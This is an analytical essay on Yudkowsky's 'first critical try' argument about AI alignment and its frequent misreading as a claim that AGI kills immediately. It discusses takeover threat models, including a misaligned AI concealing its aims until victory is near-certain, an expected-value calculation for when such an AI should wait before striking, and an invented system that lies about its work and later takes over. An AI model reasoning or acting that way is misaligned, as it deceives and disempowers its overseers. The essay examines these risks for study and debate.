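# The "first critical try" in AI alignment, and its misreading as a claim that AGI kills at once

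## What does it mean that alignment must work on the first critical try?

In the debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, uses "first critical try" to mean the first time people operate an AI that could kill everyone on Earth if it had the wrong aims. He argues that the methods for giving an AI acceptable aims must work that time, because if they fail nobody will be left to improve them. The claim is about how many attempts people get, but many have taken it to mean that an AI would kill everyone as soon as it existed.

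Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, including strategy and science. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from AGI to ASI, and researchers disagree about how long it would last. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue aims compatible with human survival and with what its makers intend. Yudkowsky's standard for alignment is very low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a huge engineering task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. In his argument, "unaligned" means lethal, so an AI with merely imperfect values could still count as aligned.

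Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. By MIRI's account, its founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such an AI would be a problem in its own right, and the institute shifted most of its research to alignment. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the research would succeed in time, and from 2023 they put much of their effort into warning the public instead. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

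### Item 3 of the 2022 list

The usual source for the phrase is item 3 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which Yudkowsky published in June 2022. He writes that alignment has to be right on the "'first critical try' at operating at a 'dangerous' level of intelligence", and that unaligned operation at that level kills everybody, "and then we don't get to try again". MIRI later published its own edition of the list with a new introduction and some edits, such as changing a "pivotal act" in item 6 to a "pivotal use". Item 3 is word for word the same, apart from a closing parenthesis in which Yudkowsky had complained that scientific education leaves people unprepared for problems that no authority supervises. Any confusion about the item therefore does not come from a difference between the two versions.

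Yudkowsky explains "dangerous" in terms of what a system can do. One of his examples is an AI that could design technology capable of killing huge numbers of people, whether its makers had authorised the work or the AI had found an outsider to do the physical part. Another is an AI that could break into computers and build something smarter than itself on them. A third is an AI that understands people well enough to manipulate them and has a two-way channel to them, permitted or not. Any chatbot already has such a channel, so it would need only the skill to meet this description. Yudkowsky also includes an AI that could improve itself until it had such abilities.

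None of these examples depends on when the system was first switched on. An AI could run harmlessly for months and fit one of the descriptions only after an upgrade, or after its owners connected it to something new. So "try" is best understood as the whole time a system operates at a dangerous level.

A try in this sense also contains many smaller attempts. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of a shoe company. A designer can throw away a bad shoe and make another, but the founders get only one try at the company, because eventually the money or the employees' hope runs out. People running a dangerous AI might likewise make and fix many small mistakes within their one try. They also might not know that the try has begun, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024).

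"Critical" means that failure is irretrievable. In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky suggests the name "Irretrievability Problem", which listeners might find harder to mishear than "one shot". A commenter on *Irretrievability* at the web forum LessWrong defined a try as critical if the act of trying is likely to prevent further attempts, and gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If there is time to send a mission, watch it fail and send another, the asteroid sets a deadline but there need not be a critical try. Relying on a shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could check the shield until the asteroid arrived.

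Whether a failure can be undone is a separate question from how likely it is. Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a newly bought bottle of water. The sip is a critical try with respect to deadly poison, because the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because poison is so improbable. Yudkowsky thinks failure with a dangerous AI is close to certain on the present course, and he needs the rest of his list to argue for that. In *The Problem*, a 2025 briefing, MIRI's research leadership put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 percent if governments do not step in aggressively. That estimate rests on separate arguments that developers cannot yet give an AI the goals they choose, so someone could accept all of item 3 and still arrive at a much lower estimate.

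"First" is the easiest of the three words to misunderstand, since many AI systems have already been built. It means that nobody has made an earlier attempt under the same conditions. Yudkowsky's example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe that left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked through a valve, gathered in the feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics more or less exactly, but this was still the first Mars Observer mission, and a test in a vacuum chamber on the ground would not have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

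Being first is also a matter of degree. Another commenter on *Irretrievability* suggested that the less a try resembles all the previous tries put together, the more it counts as a first. That seems right, and it means people can accept the phrase "first critical try" while disagreeing about how new the conditions will be.

### Engineering with and without retries

Most engineering allows retries. If a toaster has a flaw, the manufacturer can build another. A programmer whose code fails can rewrite a line and run it again, and Yudkowsky remarks that programmers would achieve much less if they could compile only once. AI developers depend on retries as heavily as anyone. MIRI describes modern AI methods as failing repeatedly and learning from the failures until something works, and today's chatbots got their apparent obedience through a long process of that kind. Item 3 is about the point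 where developers can no longer work this way, because a failure kills the people who would have learned from it.

Engineers can make a one-shot project more forgiving by building in a way to correct mistakes later. NASA did this with Viking 1, a lander that operated on Mars for six years and could accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent it an update to look after its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and nobody ever regained contact. Yudkowsky's point is that the radio link, though not pointless, left the lander as far away as ever, so any fault in the link itself put the engineers back where they would have been without one. An off switch for an AI, or a procedure for retraining it, could fail in the same way.

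Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment if they had enough retries. In item 3 he imagines that every time an AGI destroyed everything, humanity could go back four years and start again. He says it would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He makes a similar point in the preamble, where he says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future with all the simple methods that turn out to be reliable. He compares these methods to a change in the function that determines how strongly an artificial neuron responds to its input. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, which is complicated and fragile, before the field settled on a far simpler function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Yudkowsky expects the first critical try to arrive while alignment methods are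 still complicated and fragile, as the sigmoid was.

So the claim is that alignment is difficult under particular constraints, only one of which is the lack of safe retries with the full-powered system. In item 4 Yudkowsky adds a time limit, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within about two years of the leading developer gaining that ability. He thinks either constraint alone would be a severe challenge by historical standards.

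People have sometimes got complicated things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. They generally do this by practising in similar enough situations with lower stakes, until they have good reason to expect success. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this happens. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for their book, they credit such successes to engineers with robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they say the field of AI clearly lacks. The important disagreement is whether weaker AIs are similar enough to practise on.

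### The argument as four premises

"Dangerous level of intelligence" is vague, so most careful discussions replace it with decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning the ability of one or more AIs to disempower all of humanity if they tried. The first critical try then begins when an AI first has a DSA. Carlsmith prefers this definition because it identifies the moment when human safety starts to depend on what an AI chooses. From then on, a takeover attempt that would have failed earlier would succeed, so only the AI's motives prevent one.

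Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt has some probability of success, so there may be no exact moment at which an AI acquires a DSA, only a series of systems with better and better odds. One commenter on his essay objected that people could lose meaningful control of events before any AI, or group of AIs, had a DSA. The commenter would call a try critical if people are unlikely to stop the process once it has started, whether because they cannot or will not. The objection is fair, and accepting it would widen the claim. The definition based on DSA is still more useful for following the dispute, since Yudkowsky's examples all concern what an AI is able to do. There are several kinds of DSA, depending on whether one AI or many would be needed.

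With that definition, the argument runs as follows.

1. At some point one or more AIs will be able to defeat humanity, which is to say that they will have a DSA.
2. An unaligned AI in that position would at some point use its ability.
3. If it did, there would be no second attempt at alignment.
4. All the evidence available beforehand comes from different conditions, in which AIs could not defeat humanity.

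If all four premises are true, alignment has to work the first time in conditions where nobody has been able to test it. None of them includes a date for the takeover, and an AI that waited for years would satisfy premise 2.

The premises are not equally strong. MIRI's main argument for premise 1 is that AI has no reason to stop at human ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human in three days, without seeing any human games. But Go is very different from world politics, and better-than-human skill at strategy does not automatically defeat eight billion people who own the power stations. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any single AI will ever have a DSA. He wants people to try to prevent it by keeping power spread out and defensive technology strong. He finds it harder to see how they could prevent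 a large population of AIs from having one collectively.

Premise 2 rests on two older ideas, which MIRI summarises in its edition of the list. Orthogonality means that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so an intelligent AI need not be kind. Instrumental convergence means that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding interference. An AI with no hostility towards people might still remove them, because they use things it could use and might switch it off or change its goal. An earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), took a similar but more cautious view, that AIs with problematic objectives would "plausibly" have incentives to seek power over humans. "Plausibly" makes this claim a good deal weaker, so it gives a reason to worry but does not establish the full premise.

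Premise 3 is close to true by definition if everyone is dead. If the AI disempowers people but leaves them alive, the premise holds only if they never regain power.

Yudkowsky and his critics have argued most about premise 4. In item 3 he grants that "we can gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems", but he denies that people could keep learning from the worst errors once the systems are powerful enough. An essay on the book in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, lists several questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled, including how hard alignment is, "what will happen before the first superhuman AI system is built", and whether a misaligned AI would win.

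The two authors explain the difference in conditions with a co-worker named Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, and you test him by first making him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well. But the townspeople were watching, and they could still have beaten him up and refused him the real job, so Bob had the same reasons to behave whether he was decent or scheming. He also never had the option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament. An AI in a laboratory is in a similar position if it correctly judges that it could not take over. *A Closer Look at Before and After* considers a way around this, in which researchers with a good enough theory of how AIs think recreate in the laboratory the state of mind an AI would have if it had a real chance to take over. The result would be only as reliable as the theory, including its account of how an AI's mind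 changes on the way to superintelligence, and the critical try would be the first real test of that account.

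## How does this differ from saying that AGI kills as soon as it is created?

The argument involves four events: developers create an AI, the AI becomes able to defeat humanity, it acts on that ability, and people lose any chance of correcting the mistake. Saying that an AGI would kill everyone as soon as it existed implies that all four happen on roughly the same day. The first-critical-try claim does not specify the time between one event and the next, which could be an afternoon or twenty years.

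The order can vary a little too. People might already have lost the chance to correct the mistake by the time the AI does anything openly hostile, for instance if it has copied itself to computers that nobody knows about.

### An example with dates

Suppose a company finishes training a system on 1 March 2031. Its researchers study it for eighteen months. Twice they catch it lying about its work, and each time they retrain it until the lying stops. On 1 September 2032 they install an upgrade and set thousands of copies to work on the company's own research. From that day the system could defeat humanity if it tried, though nobody has a test that would reveal this. It behaves impeccably until 1 September 2033, when it tries to defeat humanity. The struggle lasts about ten weeks, and by the middle of November people can no longer shut it down.

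The immediate-killing reading was already false of this system on 2 March 2031, because everyone was still alive. The first-critical-try claim fits the whole story. The critical try began with the upgrade in September 2032, after the eighteen months of study and the two lies. For the next year, people's safety depended entirely on the system's aims, which they discovered at the end of that year.

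The claim would fit just as well if the year of good behaviour lasted a decade, or if the whole story took a weekend. It would not fit if, by the middle of November, people had beaten the system, worked out what was wrong with its aims and trained a better one. They would then have had a second attempt, so the failure of 2033, however terrible, would not have been critical. Their victory would also suggest that the system never had a decisive strategic advantage.

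### Speed and recovery

How soon a failure comes is a separate question from whether anyone can recover from it, so there are four possible combinations. In the table, recovery means recovery for humanity as a whole, since the people a disaster kills can't recover even if humanity does.

| | Recoverable | Irretrievable |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | The Castle Bravo nuclear test, 1954 | A nuclear test that sets the atmosphere on fire (hypothetical) |
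| **Delayed** | The Chernobyl explosion, 1986, after years of operation | The invented AI system, which acts in 2033 |

Castle Bravo was an American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused many deaths, though the number is disputed. The failure was immediate, but the designers survived and could work out what had gone wrong. Nobody would have survived to do that if the bomb had ignited the atmosphere, a possibility that physicists considered and dismissed before the first atomic test in 1945.

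Reactors of the Chernobyl design ran for years before one exploded in 1986. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* wrote that at least two people had described the danger beforehand in classified reports. The authorities thought the technical fix too expensive and relied on a rule in the operating manual, but the control room had no display for the number operators needed to follow it. Engineers made the fix after the explosion.

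An AGI that killed everyone on its first day would belong with the burning atmosphere, since the failure would be both immediate and irretrievable. But an irretrievable failure can also be slow, as with the invented system, which took two years and eight months to reach the same result. Proving that an AGI would not kill at once therefore does not rule out the delayed, irretrievable failures in the bottom right of the table.

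Yudkowsky's comparison with "gambler's ruin", the mathematical term for a bettor losing all her money and being unable to continue, helps explain the difference. If a gambler bets everything she has each time, with a 90 percent chance of winning, she will probably win the first bet. The chance that she is still playing after ten bets is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. She might be ruined on the first bet or the fortieth, and in either case she cannot bet again.

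### Why a misaligned AI might wait

In Yudkowsky's account, a misaligned superintelligence has a reason to wait. In the introduction to MIRI's edition of the list, he writes that such an AI would want to persuade its programmers that it is friendly, and to "give no sign of value misalignment until they've achieved near-certainty of victory". If it revealed hostile aims too early, its owners could retrain it or switch it off before it achieved them, and it would lose very little by behaving well in the meantime. The problems that developers should expect, according to item 13 of the list, include an AI that deliberately changes how it acts to look more aligned than it is.

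People do this too, which is why Bob's good behaviour as mock dictator proved so little. Yudkowsky also gives an example with money, in which a sensible thief repays ten dollars if he hopes to be trusted with a billion.

Suppose an AI would win with probability *p* if it acted today and with probability *q* if it acted in a year. Let *r* be the probability that it loses its chance in the meantime, because its owners replace it or a rival AI wins first. If it cares only about winning eventually, it should wait whenever (1 − *r*) × *q* is greater than *p*. With a 60 percent chance today, a 95 percent chance next year and a 10 percent risk of losing its chance in between, waiting gives it about an 86 percent chance of winning, so it waits. If that risk were 50 percent, waiting would give it less than a 48 percent chance, so it should act now. One explanation for the quiet year in the invented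 example is that the upgrade gave the system a good chance of winning, but it waited for a better one.

The same calculation could also favor acting early. Yudkowsky expects rival developers to catch up within about two years, and they would threaten the first AI as well as everyone else, so it might not be able to wait long. An AI could also misjudge its chances, strike too soon and lose. Some misaligned AIs might have no plan at all. One commenter on *Irretrievability* distinguished an AI that schemes to seize power from one that cheats on its tasks or pursues muddled aims, and thought that only the schemer would make failure existential. The case for expecting a delay therefore depends on the AI having long-term goals and being good at planning.

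Yudkowsky's own story of how an AI might kill everyone, in item 2 of the list, also takes time. The AI gets onto the internet, orders materials from commercial suppliers, and bribes or persuades someone who does not know an AI is involved to do some physical work. The result of that work has to produce further tools, which must multiply and spread before they are any use. Only the final attack is sudden, because the AI times everything to strike together. Before it kills anyone, the AI has dealt with several firms and at least one person, any of whom might have become suspicious. The story does not commit Yudkowsky to a long delay, though, because he offers it as the minimum he expects a real superintelligence to be capable of.

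### The two Mars probes

Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability* on 4 May 2026, and its three main examples are all failures that took a while to arrive. The Viking 1 lander took longest after it began work. According to NASA's *Viking 1*, the agency's page on the mission, it touched down on 20 July 1976 and stopped operating on 11 November 1982, the day of the faulty battery update. Engineers had programmed it to go on until December 1994, as JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* (1980) records. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which managed the Viking programme for NASA.)

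The engineers spent several months sending commands based on detailed studies of what might have gone wrong. By April 1983 they had concluded that they probably could not restore contact, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983). Their remaining hope was a program on the lander that would start a transmission without any command from Earth, and they planned to listen for it on 5 May. This backup to the radio link for updates did not restore contact either.

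Yudkowsky mistakenly writes that the lander's antenna no longer pointed at the orbiter, the companion craft that had carried it to Mars. NASA had shut down the orbiter on 7 August 1980, when it ran out of the propellant that controlled its orientation, so by 1982 the lander must have been in direct contact with Earth. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, and NASA's page contains another illustration he could have used. When the batteries of the first Viking spacecraft ran down before launch, NASA sent the second spacecraft in its place, but it lost the lander while trying to deal with a battery problem on Mars.

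Viking is an awkward example for a pessimist, though, because NASA landed successfully on its first attempt, and landing was surely the harder part of the mission. Nobody had made a fully successful landing on Mars before. A Soviet lander had reached the surface intact in 1971, but its controllers lost contact within seconds. NASA also had a second lander on the way, so a crash would not have ended the programme.

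NASA lost the other probe, the Mars Observer, on 21 August 1993, eleven months after launch. Yudkowsky says it exploded when the engine restarted, but the investigators placed the explosion a little earlier. According to a Los Angeles Times (1994) article, the fuel tanks needed high pressure before any major manoeuvre, and the team expected to make none between Earth and Mars, so it put off pressurising them until the probe arrived. Controllers switched off the communications gear during the procedure to avoid damaging it, and never heard from the probe again. Another Los Angeles Times (1994) report described the voyage up to that point as uneventful.

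The radio was off, so nobody had data from the failure itself. The investigation board considered 60 scenarios and found no "smoking gun", according to the American Institute of Physics. It settled on a massive failure in the pressurisation side of the propulsion system by elimination. In its report (NASA, 1993), the board named leakage of oxidizer through the check valves as the most probable cause, and listed a pressure regulator failure and a fault in the power electronics as possible causes. Yudkowsky rightly calls the leak a best guess.

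If the guess is right, it supports his argument better than his own account does. NASA had taken the propulsion system from a satellite that orbited Earth, according to Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures* (2023), an article on the mission's history. The system's designers had never meant it to spend months in space before pressurisation. So NASA used the design in conditions it did not suit, and the flight looked fine for eleven months.

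### The Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 against another German invasion. On his account, the French prepared very thoroughly for a repeat of the First World War, with air-conditioned forts supplied by underground railways. They left a gap at the heavily forested Ardennes because they thought an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops into its path. In May 1940 the Germans came through too quickly for that plan to work, and France fell. Yudkowsky makes the point, as a joke, that France could not go back to 1929 and extend the forts.

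Historians might object to this account. France built fortresses before both world wars partly to close off certain lines of attack and channel an offensive elsewhere, according to ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), a series by the historian Bret Devereaux. A commenter on *Irretrievability* cited Devereaux and argued that the Maginot Line did what its planners wanted, which was to avoid years of attrition by forcing the Germans into one great battle, preferably in Belgium. The French field army then lost that battle. The commenter said the planners had expected to lose some colonies and a lot of money if they were defeated, but not that Germany would occupy Paris, and added that France still had fewer than half as many casualties as in the previous war.

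A reply brought up French war games that had revealed the danger in the Ardennes, which the high command had explained away, and asked whether that wasn't enough to lose the war. The commenter agreed that France had made a fatal error, and did not think the correction undermined Yudkowsky's main point.

That seems right. If the forts worked, Yudkowsky has blamed the wrong part of the French plan, and the story is no longer an example of a defence that collapsed when it was finally tested. But the French position then looks even more like a critical try, because the planners had deliberately staked the war on a single battle. The analogy is weaker in another way, because France could not have recovered on its own, but Allied armies drove the Germans out in 1944. Humanity would have no allies to rescue it, so the AI case is worse.

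### Survivable parts and a fatal whole

Yudkowsky uses the French example to criticize the fallacy of composition, which here means inferring that people can survive the whole because they can survive each of its parts. He imagines officials in 1929 rejecting the idea that a country gets only one try at a war. They argue that there will be many clashes between French and German soldiers, and that France won't fall the moment one Frenchman does. They are right about the clashes, but it doesn't follow that France can survive losing the war. Similarly, the Mars Observer's controllers no doubt corrected some errors during the flight, and the company in the invented example recovered from two lies.

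The officials also object that German soldiers can't teleport into Paris. Yudkowsky answers that being able to imagine a faster, less forgiving kind of war does not make the real kind forgiving. The Germans needed only to cross the Ardennes before France could respond. Later in the essay, he says it distorts his view to claim that he predicts a superintelligence would win instantly.

Someone who hears "one try" and concludes that the first mistake must kill everyone makes the opposite error, called the fallacy of division. They assume that whatever is true of the whole is true of each part. The losing side in a war may never recover from it, even though it could have recovered from almost any one of the skirmishes.

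However, many projects made of survivable parts are themselves survivable, so identifying the fallacy of composition does not prove that the whole is fatal. A long record of recovering from small problems might even be good evidence that the whole is survivable, if the small problems resemble the large one closely enough.

### Both sides have one try

A commenter on *Irretrievability* objected that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked. The commenter argued that both sides in any war are in this position, yet one of them often wins. With no other information, each side might start with a 50 percent chance, which is hardly a curse. The commenter agrees with Yudkowsky that aligning a superintelligence is very hard, but attributes this to other things, including the difference between safe tests and the real situation, and how demanding the task itself is. Winning a war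 only requires blundering less than the enemy, whereas reaching Mars requires getting extremely flammable fuel and delicate equipment through heat, vibration, radiation and vacuum.

Another commenter noted that a single contest is better for the weaker side than a series. If the stronger of two players wins 70 percent of individual games, she wins about 84 percent of best-of-five matches, so her opponent should prefer to play once. The commenter's example was *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which people catch a misaligned AI called Agent-4 on its first critical try. Agent-4 would have had a better chance if it could have tried again after being caught, so a lack of retries can help people as well as hurt them.

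One commenter asked whether this means that an AI's first attempt at takeover would probably fail. Someone replied that the AI would be like an adult who has only one try at beating a baby at chess but is in no danger of losing. The first commenter answered that a player can check everything about a chess game in advance, whereas human society is full of reactions that nobody can predict, and the first AI to attempt a takeover would have no experimental data on them. Others doubted that the AI would be limited to one attempt, because it could try another plan if the first failed and nobody noticed or could trace it.

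None of them settled the matter, but being able to wait would favor the AI. Germany chose the date and route of its attack, and France had to be ready for whatever it chose. An AI that could hide its aims would have the same advantage. It would lose much of that advantage if people could detect its aims early, or if it had to rush because its owners were about to replace it.

Another objection is that calling a problem "one-shot" adds nothing to saying that it risks extinction, because extinction is always irreversible. The commenter who raised it asked whether global warming would also count as one-shot if it could eventually kill everyone. Other commenters replied that people can try one way of limiting warming, watch it fail and try another, but could not do this with a dangerous AI. The label therefore distinguishes between two problems that could both end in extinction.

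Yudkowsky also chose his examples, and all of them are failures. A commenter who is a former aerospace engineer gave figures for cubesats, very small satellites that universities and small companies often build from standard components. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 percent. The commenter credited most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of the same satellite and to builders who bought parts that had already flown, both of which amount to retries.

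About half of the early cubesats worked for at least a few days, even though nobody could repair them in orbit. But the same commenter, a former engineer, also estimated the odds for a much harder project, in which a clever, well-funded team with no sense of danger tries to land a probe on the Moon or Mars at the first attempt. Yudkowsky had written that even 10 percent would be a crazy figure for such a team. After working through the rocket, the upper stage and the landing, the commenter put the odds at about 0.3 percent.

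## Why has the claim been read as one about immediate killing?

The claim's placement is part of the reason. In the 2022 list, it is item 3, after two items that have a lot to do with speed, and item 2 ends with an image of everyone on Earth dropping dead. Anyone reading in order still has that image in mind when they reach the line about not being able to try again.

### "Within the same second"

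Yudkowsky argues in item 2 that a sufficiently intelligent AI could defeat humanity. In MIRI's edition of the list, he concludes that losing to such a system "looks at least as deadly as" everybody suddenly falling over dead "within the same second".

The sentence describes how an attack ends. In item 2, the last stage of the AI's long preparations is to release microscopic machines that ride the jet stream around the planet, enter people's blood and hide there until a timer goes off. Everyone can die in the same second only because the machines have already reached everyone. Yudkowsky also doesn't say how long the AI had existed before it began preparing, so the story doesn't specify how long after its creation people die.

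Item 1 does concern speed. Yudkowsky notes that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He warns that events won't naturally happen "on a timescale that makes it easy for us to react". This is a modest claim, since reacting could be difficult even with several years' notice, and he allows that people might change the timescale. But a day is the only period he mentions, and readers could easily assume that he expects the world to end that quickly.

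The wording of item 3 also contributes to this reading, because it describes unaligned operation as something that "kills everybody" without mentioning how long that might take. Few readers will think of a slow cause straight after item 2, even though people also use "kills" for slow causes, as in the health warning that smoking kills.

Other people worried about AI have tied the deadline for solving alignment to the system's creation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis, contrasts AI with cars, which people built first and fitted with seatbelts later. It argues that the risk of extinction rules out trial and error, so people must solve alignment before they train "transformatively smart" agents. This sets a deadline for the work but leaves open when anyone would die.

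### The foom debate

Yudkowsky's reputation for predicting a very fast takeoff is older than the list. In late 2008 he and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

On 10 December 2008 Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's view as the claim that a single AI would grow "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this would take about sixty doublings of its abilities, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that so much growth in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps in the final stage, once the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested "some number of years" for the AI to reach a critical point, and a further hundredfold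 to millionfold improvement from there to nanotechnology. The next day, in a list of his positions, he wrote that a foom would probably look fast to humans if it happened at all, but that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument".

Yudkowsky had mentioned a week himself, remarking that it only sounds short to a human and is 10^49 Planck intervals, a Planck interval being roughly the shortest time that means anything in physics. Hanson said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. A casual reader of the argument could easily have taken a week to be Yudkowsky's figure, because his first correction was in a comment under Hanson's post.

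Hanson also saw why the difference mattered. If a two-year foom became visible after one year, he wrote, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard-of. They were now arguing about whether people would notice the AI in time to stop it, a question that matters only if the AI does not win immediately.

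In the same list of positions, Yudkowsky wrote that good AI researchers understand that "a single misstep could be fatal". He also described an AI that rewrites itself haphazardly, so that its values may drift until it is clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserve them. In this account, its values then stay fixed and people lose the chance to correct it, which could happen before it has harmed anyone. But Yudkowsky presented this as part of a foom, so anyone who learned about irretrievable mistakes from this debate learned about them through a scenario in which AI improves very quickly.

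Later authors continued to link the speed of takeoff to the number of chances people would have. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, writes that a soft takeoff, lasting perhaps many months or years, may give people opportunities to intervene if the first systems have design flaws. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, warns that a takeoff lasting months or even minutes would leave very little time to solve the problem of control if people had not already solved it. Both points are reasonable, because a fast takeoff probably does mean fewer chances, but it doesn't follow that a slow one must provide plenty. Carlsmith writes that some people he has met assume misaligned AI threatens human survival only in special circumstances, such as a fast takeoff or one group getting far ahead of the rest. He suggests that this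 might be because earlier writing emphasized these scenarios.

### Who has actually said it?

Some people who merge the two claims agree with Yudkowsky. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who accepts most of Yudkowsky's list, summarised it in *On AGI Ruin* (2022). His first point is "Creating a powerful unsafe AGI quickly kills everyone. No second chances." The first sentence is about how soon people die after the AGI is created, and the second is about retries. Mowshowitz says he fully agrees with this point for all practical purposes, so he did not intend it as a caricature.

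His longer comments are more careful. His response to item 3 doesn't mention speed, and he allows that the chance of a second attempt is very low but not zero. Elsewhere in the summary, he treats the deadliness of a failed attempt and the shortage of time as separate obstacles. But he put the summary at the top of his post because he thought people would read it there, and anyone who stopped after its first point would have learned the immediate-killing version from a supporter.

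Critics who explicitly read the claim as one about immediate killing are hard to find. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky complains that people turn his warning into "ASI would win instantaneously because FOOM", but he does not name anyone who has done so. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered four passages by AI safety researchers as examples of what Yudkowsky was arguing against. In all four, the researchers discuss how much people can learn from earlier AI systems, and none of them accuses Yudkowsky of predicting an instant defeat.

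Published attacks on the wider case for danger come closer to this reading. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies to an article calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence. It says "doomers" believe that today's systems are fast approaching "a sharp transition" to runaway superintelligence, "at which point they may escape human control" and possibly wipe out humanity. That belief is about how suddenly superintelligence will arrive, and the words "may" and "possibly" leave open what happens next and when.

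Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected no such transition. In 2023 he told the BBC that progressive advances might lead to an AI as powerful as a rat's brain, according to Voonze's *Godfather of AI says warnings that it's a threat to humanity are "ridiculous"*. He said it would not take over the world, because it would still run in a data centre with an off switch. A French article from October 2026, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, says he expects AI to reach the level of a rat, then a dog, then a human. It contrasts him with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who it says expects AI to emerge rapidly and perhaps suddenly. LeCun does not claim in these remarks that his opponents predict death on the first day. His argument about the off switch concerns recovery, since the switch would help only if people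 noticed the danger while it still worked.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related complaint, quoted in Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He says doom scenarios treat superintelligence as "perfect omniscience", whereas any real system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, an AI would need time to find out what works, which makes an instant victory less likely. But Pinker doesn't mention timing, and Alexander replies that his own argument requires only that AI will at some point become smarter than people.

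The misreading is easier to spot in how people answer the claim. One commenter on *Irretrievability* wanted to be able to mention a first critical try without everyone replying that takeoff will be smooth. That reply would be a good answer to the claim that an AGI kills at once, so someone who offers it as a complete answer has probably understood the claim that way. The reply could also begin a better argument, that gradual progress gives people more practice, and someone making that argument hasn't misread the claim.

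### Motive or wording?

Yudkowsky thinks people misread him because his real argument is so damaging to their position. To answer it, they would have to argue that the gap between the AIs people can safely test and a dangerous superintelligence is smaller than the gap between the Mars Observer's ground tests and its flight. He thinks they would rather not defend that in public. As his main evidence, he says that members of Congress, their staff and national security professionals often grasp the idea immediately, while the people who can't repeat it back mostly belong to AI companies, parts of the AI profession and groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker.

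This fits Yudkowsky's explanation, since people who work on AI have more to lose if he is right. But it would equally fit if they were misled by what they had already read and heard. Congressional staff probably haven't read the 2008 debate, and they don't use "one-shot" as a technical term. In machine learning, one-shot learning means learning a new task from a single example. The commenter who pointed this out also mentioned video games, where an enemy "one-shots" a player by killing them with a single blow. The gaming sense is very close to the immediate-killing reading, while the machine-learning sense seems more likely to cause confusion about learning. The commenter thought these meanings explained only some of the misunderstandings and did not rule out motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky also accepts that what people have heard before matters, since he makes an exception for officials whom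 earlier misinterpretations have "contaminated".

The term "one-shot" can't fully explain the misreading, because item 3 doesn't contain it. Item 3 uses the word "try", which suggests a single act, such as pressing a switch or running a program. The forum post *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* compares the problem to getting software to work on its first test, which it calls incredibly rare. The post interprets item 3 correctly and asks whether data from non-critical tries would be enough. But a software test may be over in moments, so someone who remembered only the comparison might picture an AGI that either works or kills everyone on its first run. Yudkowsky's image of programmers who can compile only once could mislead readers in the same way.

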